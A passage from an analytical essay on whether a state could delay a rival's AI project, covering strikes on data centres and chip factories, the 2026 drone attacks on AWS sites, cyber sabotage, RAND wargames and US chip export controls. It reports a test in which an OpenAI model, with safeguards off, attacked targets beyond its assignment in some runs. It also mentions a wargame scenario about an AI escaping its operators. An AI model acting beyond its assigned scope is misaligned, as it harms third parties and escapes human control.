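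Chip factories are an attacker's best target early on, when a project still needs most of its chips, but at that stage nobody can be sure that the project is dangerous. By the time powerful models have provided evidence of danger, most of the project's chips are installed, and destroying factories gains much less.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

The victim can also make better use of its remaining compute. Before an attack, a country's chips belong to many companies, which use a large part of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could seize most of the surviving chips for the country's leading AI project. In the model, the leading company receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and spends all of it on research.

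A government could offset much or all of the lost research compute by giving its leading company most of what survives. If a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company owns 20, then under the model's assumptions the company normally spends 37 percent of its compute on customers and has 12.6 units left for research. If an attack destroys 80 of the country's 100 units and the government gives the company 90 percent of the remaining 20, the company has 18 units for research, more than before the attack. If the attack destroys 90 units, the company gets nine, a loss of less than a third.

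The author finds that this reallocation offsets nearly all the effect of even a combined attack on data centres and factories. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading project can end up better off than if there had been no attack. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, might frighten the US government into giving one American company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

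Pooling a country's remaining chips after an attack offsets the damage only to the extent that the attack caused the pooling. The delay is measured from a schedule on which the country never pools its chips, but the author also thinks that the fears that lead one state to attack would lead the other to nationalise its AI industry. If the government was going to pool its chips anyway, the attack destroys compute that the leading project would soon have had, and pooling the rest does not win back any of the lost time.

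Pooling the surviving chips would also deprive companies and public services of AI systems they had come to depend on, in the middle of a crisis. Because the attacker would have aimed at the largest sites, the remaining chips would be spread across many places, and the leading project could combine them only if it could train across long distances.

### Why a Chinese strike is harder than an American one

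The model's author thinks an American attack on China's compute would be very difficult and a Chinese attack on America's would be almost infeasible. The United States has several times as much compute as China, so China would have more sites to destroy. The sites are also across the Pacific, and China's armed forces are much less able to fight at that distance.

China would also hurt itself by attacking the chip supply, because its AI companies rely heavily on Nvidia processors made in Taiwan, some of them smuggled. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would lose compute when it has less to spare, and would probably end up further behind than before.

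This asymmetry is weaker for factories than for data centres. Taiwan is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, so China can reach the factories that matter most to American AI without firing at American territory. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that faster progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and escalating rhetoric could lead Beijing to look for ways to slow American AI. It also notes that China's economic leverage may shrink over time.

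An attack on Taiwan's factories would do the most damage if it came early, and TSMC's newer plants in Arizona make such an attack a little less effective each year. It would also risk war with the United States. Still, anyone who argues that China cannot seriously harm American AI has to account for Taiwan as well as the number of data centres in Virginia and Texas.

### How much depends on the assumptions

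The three-year limit depends most on fast software progress. The author says it holds as long as there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI faster and faster. Without one, better algorithms would make up for less of the lost compute, and an attack would gain more time. But superintelligence would also be further away, so a rival would have less reason to attack. A government that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has the strongest motive to attack but should expect the least delay, so v and D move in opposite directions in the cost condition set out earlier.

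The model also assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate. The author concedes that investors and insurers would be wary of putting billions into new facilities that could also be attacked, and that the government might have to pay instead. A government that thought AI decisive probably would pay, but one that had been lukewarm about AI might let construction slow down, and new capacity would then not make up for the losses. The assumption is therefore most likely to hold for a rival that considers AI decisive, which is also the kind most worth attacking.

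Electricity could make a larger difference. The wash-out calculation counts a chip as working once it is delivered, but a chip also needs a building with power and cooling. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres and found that the wait for power affects their returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Projects already queue for grid connections. Large transformers are also scarce, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at more than two years in 2025.

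Suppose the attack in the earlier example also left the country unable to power new chips for a year. It would spend the year with 0.1 units instead of growing to 2.1. The chips would still be there when the power returned, so the extra delay would last about as long as the outage. An attacker that hit transformers could therefore turn a four-month delay into one of a year or more without destroying any more chips. The victim could respond by using gas turbines or taking electricity from other users. The attack would also black out civilians, which would make a severe response more likely.

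The model leaves out staff. Losing a few hundred senior researchers might slow a project more than losing a data centre, since the project couldn't buy replacements as it could for hardware. No one has estimated that delay.

Finally, the data on China is poor. The Epoch datasets contain so few Chinese sites that the author relied on other researchers for China's share of world compute, and lowered that share to 9 percent by the date of the attack. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images, and most of those sources work better in an open society. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank study of Chinese strategy, Beijing is likely to conceal its strengths and weaknesses, partly to prevent a clash before it is ready. An American attack might therefore destroy 90 percent of the sites on its target list but much less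 than 90 percent of China's compute.

Damage to power and staff, or a loss of investment, would make the delay longer than the model suggests, while hidden sites and faster algorithms would make it shorter. Either way, a single round of strikes on data centres seems likely to delay the project by only months unless it also stops the supply of chips or power. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise questions whether sabotage can stop a rival from making progress at all.

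### How concentrated the chips are

Most of a great power's compute is not hardened, and the largest sites are getting larger, though the case against acting alone often assumes that compute is hardened and dispersed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824, slightly more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average.

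By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it slightly more than triples each year. These sites are not secret. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes Epoch's public database, which tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits. A foreign intelligence service can presumably track them more closely.

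Looking only at the largest sites is misleading, however. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the same data, estimates in its notes that the database covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. That is the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, out of 20.2 million. Because the researchers looked for the largest sites first, most of the missing chips are probably in smaller ones.

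This suggests that the model's target count is too low. A few dozen strikes might wreck the biggest campuses in the United States without destroying anywhere near 90 percent of the country's compute. One site can also require several strikes. Epoch AI generally counts buildings within 10 kilometres of each other as a single data centre, and the model's author warns that an attacker may need to hit several halls or grid connections at each site.

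China may be more exposed. CSIS expects it to gather its scarce chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the Americans in training frontier models. A cluster of that size was the largest in the world in September 2024. If most of China's frontier training took place at a few such sites, the United States would have fewer targets to destroy, though they might be harder to identify.

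### What it would take to harden them

Fences, guards and backup generators do little to protect ordinary data centres from a missile. Burying the centres would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A buried equivalent started today might not open until the early or middle 2030s, when it could be small compared with other data centres.

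Some data centres are in old mines and bunkers, and the Chinese company Tencent has built one partly inside a mountain in Guizhou, so the engineering is possible. A frontier site is harder to bury because it uses so much power. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so an underground site using 1,000 megawatts must release about 1,000 megawatts of heat at the surface. The chips might survive an attack that destroyed the cooling plant and power lines, but they could not run until the plant and lines were repaired.

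Burying the chips under rock would not guarantee their safety either. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant built deep inside a mountain. Only American bombers carry such bombs, so burying data centres would protect American ones from China better than Chinese ones from the United States.

### Training across distant sites

Spreading chips across many sites protects a project only if the project can still use them together to train a model. In the usual method, every chip works on a share of the data and then exchanges results with all the others before the next step. Training takes so many steps that the links between chips must be extremely fast, which is easy to achieve inside a building but difficult between cities.

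DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites compare copies and merge the changes. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips did about as well as they would have by communicating at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Zachary Charles and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method improved relative to the usual one as models got bigger, but their largest model had only about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

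Start-ups have tried similar methods over the public internet. In late 2024, Prime Intellect finished training a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents. In 2025 it used scattered machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. This kind of training suits dispersed chips because the attempts can run almost anywhere, and laboratories now use much more of their compute for it than they used to.

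Large companies can solve this more simply by buying better cables. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in more than one data centre, according to its technical report on the model (2025). Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its new Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin so that they could work on the same training run. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, in *Could Decentralized Training Solve AI's Power Problem?* (2025), calculated that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen American sites at a modest extra cost.

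All of these companies want to use electricity wherever they can find it, and spreading training across sites also gives them some protection from attack. But a run that needs every site to stay synchronized may stop when one is hit, and an attacker can cut the cables instead of bombing the buildings. A project has to design its training to continue when sites are lost, which the DiLoCo approach makes easier.

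"Hardened, dispersed compute" describes a possible future better than it describes 2026. An American project's main protection today is the amount of compute in the country and how fast more is arriving. The project could split its training between distant sites, but training would be somewhat slower. A Chinese project has fewer spare chips and would replace losses more slowly, so it depends more on secrecy and on the attacker's fear of retaliation.

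### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

The only wartime attack on large commercial data centres so far is Iran's attack on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf, which followed American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. It was the first confirmed military attack on one of the biggest cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. On 1 March drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon would not comment on that claim.

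The explosions damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Amazon divides each of its regions into zones with their own power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. Several banks, a ride-hailing company and payment firms had service problems.

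Early estimates of how long Amazon's data centers would take to recover were far too optimistic. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that full recovery could take "at least a day", though Amazon was warning customers to expect prolonged repairs. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported that the company tried software fixes that did not need working buildings, but some services could not return until the repairs were done.

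In April a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not recover any data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It said it was still working on the other two zones and would give more news "in the coming months", and that it would update customers in Bahrain in early 2027.

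A few drones interrupted a single site for longer than the four months in the wash-out example. The war contributed a lot to the delay, because further attacks remained likely and Amazon had little reason to hurry expensive equipment into a danger zone when it could serve customers from elsewhere. A government would try harder to rebuild its most important AI project, but it might also have to do so under attack.

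Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. Most of them had moved their work to other regions before the losses became permanent, using backups where they had them. An AI project could protect its weights the same way, since storing a copy at a distant site costs almost nothing compared with training the model again. Training would be harder to move. A bank's website can run on a little spare capacity in Europe, but a frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and somebody else is usually using them.

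## Covert and cyber sabotage: what past operations and tests show

If a state hacked a rival's training runs and corrupted them, the rival might lose months of work without being sure that anyone had interfered. By contrast, nobody doubted who had sent the drones against Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. The possibility of covert sabotage is the strongest objection to the claim that no state can stop a peer alone. Such sabotage needs no allies, and it stays on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, where a nuclear threat is least credible.

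Covert sabotage is also demanding. The damage has to be large enough to matter but hidden well enough to avoid reprisal. Because the rival will recover, the attacker has to be able to repeat the sabotage, possibly for years.

### What Stuxnet did to Iran

The closest thing to a test is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most accounts say the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted this. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges unusable.

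Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. An earlier study, reported in Dawn, found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but not the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), thought it had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), called the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

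Iran's stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not prove that the attack failed. Barzashka concedes this in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, but she thinks Iran may have gained overall, because it guarded its plants more carefully afterwards while the rest of the world believed that the programme had suffered a major setback. Officials have reasons to think well of their own secret operations, so two years is probably an upper limit on the delay.

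Even so, that upper limit is about what the Pentagon claimed for the far more violent bombing of Iran in 2025, which counts in favour of sabotage. But Iran was a weak country, and the sabotage used a kind of weapon that nobody had seen before, whereas a leading AI company expects foreign hackers every day.

Lindsay also argued that Stuxnet took so much intelligence and engineering that only a strong state could have built it, and that governments find such weapons most attractive when deterrence makes open force too dangerous. The United States and China are both strong states that deter each other from open force, so they are likely to use sabotage against each other, though it is less clear whether it would achieve much.

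### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, explains why covert operations often disappoint. A saboteur has to make someone else's system misbehave without the owner noticing in time to stop it. Maschmeyer claims that improving an operation's speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. Speed is how quickly the operation produces its effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is whether the effect stays within the attacker's plan. A hacker in a hurry learns less about the target and makes more mistakes, and a bigger effect is harder to hide or contain.

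Russian operations against Ukraine, his main cases, fit this fairly well. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, but only for a few hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more damage, an estimated $10 billion, but it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. Stuxnet took years to develop and also spread beyond Natanz, and in 2010 a security firm found it on unrelated computers.

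An AI project illustrates the trade-off between damage and secrecy. In the earlier example of a country whose compute triples every year, a hidden fault that wasted a tenth of its compute would leave it about five weeks behind. Wasting half would leave it more than seven months behind, but engineers who watch the cost of every hour of chip time would be very unlikely to overlook that. Sabotage that misled researchers might cause a longer delay, since they could spend months on a wrong idea, though even the victim would struggle to estimate how much time it had lost.

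Repeated operations raise the risk of being identified. Suppose each operation delays the rival by four months and carries a 10 percent chance that the victim works out who did it. Delaying the rival by four years would take twelve operations, and the chance of getting through all twelve unidentified is 28 percent. The real odds would probably be worse, because a victim that discovers one operation will look for others.

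Discovery need not lead to war, however. In the cost condition set out earlier, if a year of delay is worth 100, four months is worth about 33. If the operation costs 10 and the likely reprisal would do 500 in damage, the break-even chance of reprisal is about 5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the open attack on a peer. If a year of delay is worth 1,000, the break-even chance is about 65 percent. A government that would never bomb a peer might therefore still try to sabotage it, though these numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

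A state can use sabotage to stop a rival's AI project only while the rival's security is poor. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a standoff based on sabotage requires projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. No government has much reason to keep its security within that narrow range. The US government wants American laboratories to stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights, and many of the same precautions would obstruct saboteurs.

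Wartime cyber operations also give some support to the argument about peers. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that cyber operations have helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was much stronger, as Russia was against Georgia in 2008. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two sides were more evenly matched, and Ukraine recovered quickly from the opening cyberattacks. But a battlefield operation has to work at a particular hour, while Stuxnet, the paper notes, did not have to destroy particular centrifuges on a particular day. An attack on an AI project would have the same freedom, so the war in Ukraine may make sabotage look less promising than it is.

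### What AI changes for each side

Bahrami and colleagues think the limits Maschmeyer described exist because only so many experts can study targets, write attack software and run campaigns at once. If AI does this work, an attacker could strike many systems together and replace each method as the defender blocks it. They propose comparing how fast attacks do damage with how fast the owner can repair it. If the damage comes faster, effects that would each be temporary become lasting.

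This would resemble the sustained bombing in the model of strikes on compute, but would not use bombs. If it worked against a peer, it would seriously weaken the case against acting alone. Two of the paper's five contributors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI for offensive hacking, so the paper's conclusions warrant some caution. Michael Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also expects AI to ease the shortage of experts, but does not think it will loosen every limit equally.

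In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the newest models were ahead of the previous trend on its cyber tasks.

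The institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, The Next Web reported in September 2026. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through a software supplier, without being asked to. The figure for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. More capable AI may therefore make sabotage faster and more intense but harder to control. That loss of control would matter to a government trying to stay below a nuclear power's threshold for retaliation, though it might not matter to a criminal.

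There is a good case that AI favours the attacker. An attacker needs only one way in, while the owner has to find and repair every flaw, including those in old equipment that is hard to update. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, says that AI could eventually run entire attacks without human involvement. It adds that AI's unreliability hurts defenders more, because some attackers do not mind causing unintended damage. This point seems weaker for covert action against a rival great power, where unintended damage could reveal the campaign or provoke retaliation out of proportion to the attacker's aims.

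The defender has an advantage because it owns the system. It can search the code before anybody else sees it, test repairs, and watch its networks continuously. At a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. A saboteur's most valuable asset is a flaw that the owner does not know about, and AI could make such flaws steadily scarcer.

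For two peers, the gap between their AI systems may matter more than whether AI generally favours attack. Defense One (2026) quotes the congressman Michael McCaul as putting China three to five months behind the United States in this field. That is a politician's estimate, but if it is roughly right, an American lead in AI hacking would not last through a campaign of several years. An intrusion planned with today's model would soon have to evade detection by a Chinese model that was just as good. If China stayed behind, its own intrusions would have to get past defenders with better AI.

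None of the tests measures stealth, which a covert campaign needs most. The simulated network in the British test of Mythos had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could stay hidden. A useful experiment would have equally capable models attack and defend a network for months, and measure how long the intruder stayed hidden and how much work the defender lost. Until then, nobody can convert a score on a hacking test into months of delay for an AI project. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, RAND, 2025) likewise treats both the abilities of AI-enabled cyber operations and when they will arrive as unknown.

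### Retaliation in kind

A state that identifies its saboteur can retaliate without firing missiles, as even Iran did after Stuxnet. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers whom the US government linked to Iran repeatedly knocked the websites of large American banks offline, and American officials saw this as partly a reprisal.

China could do much more. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) dates American alarm to May 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of Volt Typhoon, an extensive set of Chinese state-sponsored intrusions into American networks. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, because the choice of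 targets did not fit ordinary spying. China denies responsibility for the intrusions.

The Cipher Brief opinion article *America Is Digitally Fragile — and Our Adversaries Know It* says that much of this access has proved extremely difficult to remove. Officials have also warned, according to Defense One, that China could sabotage the ports, railways and airports that American forces need in order to deploy overseas.

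Volt Typhoon was more likely preparation for a war over Taiwan than a way to protect Chinese AI. But access to a water system is useful in any dispute, and an American president considering sabotage against a Chinese laboratory would have to allow for China using it to retaliate. General Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) that Americans "live in a big glass house". Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), argue that the United States currently has neither the defences nor a credible deterrent to deal with the threat.

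China also has reason to be careful. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, on which communications and finance depend. Outsiders cannot check the claim, but Chinese leaders evidently assume that American hackers can reach important systems. If each side can damage the other's infrastructure, small acts of sabotage may go unpunished, but a campaign that crippled an AI project would be dangerous for either country.

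US efforts to disrupt Chinese hackers also help show what cyber operations can do to a rival great power. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* says that US Cyber Command has had success against ISIS propaganda and criminal gangs. It argues that the same methods cannot stop or even much reduce China's campaigns, because private contractors, universities and technology companies all support them. The comparison is loose, since an AI project is more concentrated than a hacking industry and depends on expensive equipment, but it does suggest that a great power can keep replacing what foreign cyber operations disable.

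### Mistaking a failure for an attack

Large training runs often break down without sabotage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Failures this frequent make sabotage harder to detect, and they can also lead a government that fears sabotage to suspect it where there is none.

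Suppose a project has 100 serious unexplained failures in a year and only one is sabotage. Its investigators identify sabotage 90 percent of the time and wrongly blame an enemy for 5 percent of ordinary faults. They would blame an enemy for about five ordinary faults a year, so around 85 percent of their accusations would be false. The more successful sabotage had been in the past, the more readily leaders would believe the accusations.

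Booth and Reddie (2026) note in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that a state often cannot tell whether malicious code in its networks is there for spying, for use in a later crisis, or for an attack about to begin. If China found American code in a laboratory's cooling controls, it might reasonably prepare for an attack even if the Americans only wanted to count the chips. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about a war game on attacks against American infrastructure, raises the similar problem that officials in a crisis may not know whether a disruption is an attack or a coincidence.

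Sabotage is attractive because the victim may not know who did it, but this doubt only partly protects the attacker. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes war games in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure who was responsible. In one game, one security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed independent activists, and the National Security Agency had not decided. Some players were still willing to name Russia publicly and begin retaliating because the attack had been so severe. An attacker that relies on doubt therefore has to keep the damage modest, which also limits how long it can delay a rival's AI project.

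### How players behaved in RAND's exercises

No government has faced a serious attack on its leading AI project, so RAND has explored the possibility through role-playing games. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. Participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises an American president in an emergency, and recommend a response.

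*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions of a wargame called Cyber Surprise. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, they learn that China has built an AI system, LING MAO, that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks they had been able to enter for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan and American factories, banks and telecommunications, just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but does not settle whether the Chinese state, an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or somebody else is responsible.

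Many players wanted to act aggressively anyway, though they complained that they lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and did not even know how far comparable American models had progressed. They argued for sabotaging the system or using what access remained before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Players also said repeatedly that governments needed to plan for such a crisis in advance.

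Other games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series gave similar results. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran a scenario about rival AI projects six times and found that players gave more aggressive advice if they believed that whoever came first would gain a lasting advantage. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a different crisis four times and found that the right response depended on whom the players blamed, and that a response suited to one culprit could be incompatible with another. A further report covers seven two-hour games in which China stirred up American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide who was responsible in time for the answer to be useful.

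These exercises can show which arguments persuade experienced people and what information they find missing, but they are poor evidence of how often a real president would choose sabotage, because the groups are small and the players' mistakes have no real consequences. Exercises in which players represent only Washington also cannot show what Beijing would do next. RAND's Rich Girven describes the policy field as "largely speculative". RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game built to study when AI rivals would turn to preventive attacks, but the paper offers only initial observations and hypotheses.

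The most troubling part of Cyber Surprise is that defensive repairs start the crisis. As LING MAO repaired Chinese networks, several players reasoned that the United States had to use its access or lose it. A country that secures its AI project against sabotage may therefore tempt its rival to strike before the work is finished. The risk would be lower if the country improved its security early and gradually, while the rival still had other ways of seeing what the project was doing.

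## Observation: US chip export controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has barred companies from selling China the best AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. No other state has tried so hard or for so long to hold back a peer's AI. Unlike sabotage, the controls are public, so researchers can estimate their effects. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models seem to be only months behind.

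American officials have seldom said they wanted to stop Chinese AI outright. The Biden administration justified the first rules mainly by citing the danger that China would use advanced chips for weapons and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Donald Trump's officials later added the commercial aim of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, traces them to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware. The idea's early advocates worried about misuse by anyone, but the focus soon narrowed to China.

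Whether the controls have worked depends on which of these aims they are judged against. They have plainly failed if they were meant to stop China's AI project, but they can still succeed in preserving a US lead even as Chinese AI improves every year.

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), Washington had restricted some chipmaking equipment as early as 2019. The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating power and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, soon offered China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the barred A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying its R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

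In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data transfer between chips and tightened the one on computing power, which barred the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power but still ran trained models well. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment, some 140 companies, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. This memory matters because Chinese factories can make more processors than they have memory for.

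### Nine changes in two years

Since then American policy has changed direction repeatedly.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Announced caps on chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the caps | Looser |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended its blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own | Tighter |
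| November 2025 | Suspended that extension | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Said that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted about three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them.

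The H200 was a larger concession, since it is only two generations behind Nvidia's best chip and can train modern models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms. Officials would review each application, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

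The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The first deliveries arrived only in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, while about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

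The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent controlled chips in other countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

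### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of world compute range from about 5 to 12 percent, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* covers chips that Chinese companies own legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both, plus chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. All three measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of calculation.

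| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owned chips, end of 2025 | Sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips to mainland customers | Just over 5% of world compute |
| Epoch AI, smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | Indictments and press investigations, with an allowance for undetected cases | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% interval), median 660,000 |
| ChinaTalk, all sources | Each source added up and compared with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents | About an eighth of world compute |

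If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers supplied about a third of the compute in China. The low end of the range is the best supported, since documented cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling routes were still open in September 2026, when C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced chips through Southeast Asia to Chinese universities.

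Renting is harder to measure because a data centre's customers can be anywhere. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips abroad supply 24 percent of China's AI compute (Mint, *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*). An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts it at about 30 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) shows much wider uncertainty than those two figures suggest, with bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is nearly half the world's total, so it can only be a limit on what is possible.

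If a third of the chips inside China are smuggled and a quarter of the compute China uses is rented, then only about half of its compute comes from chips it made or bought legally. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different dates, but it shows how far China has gotten around the controls.

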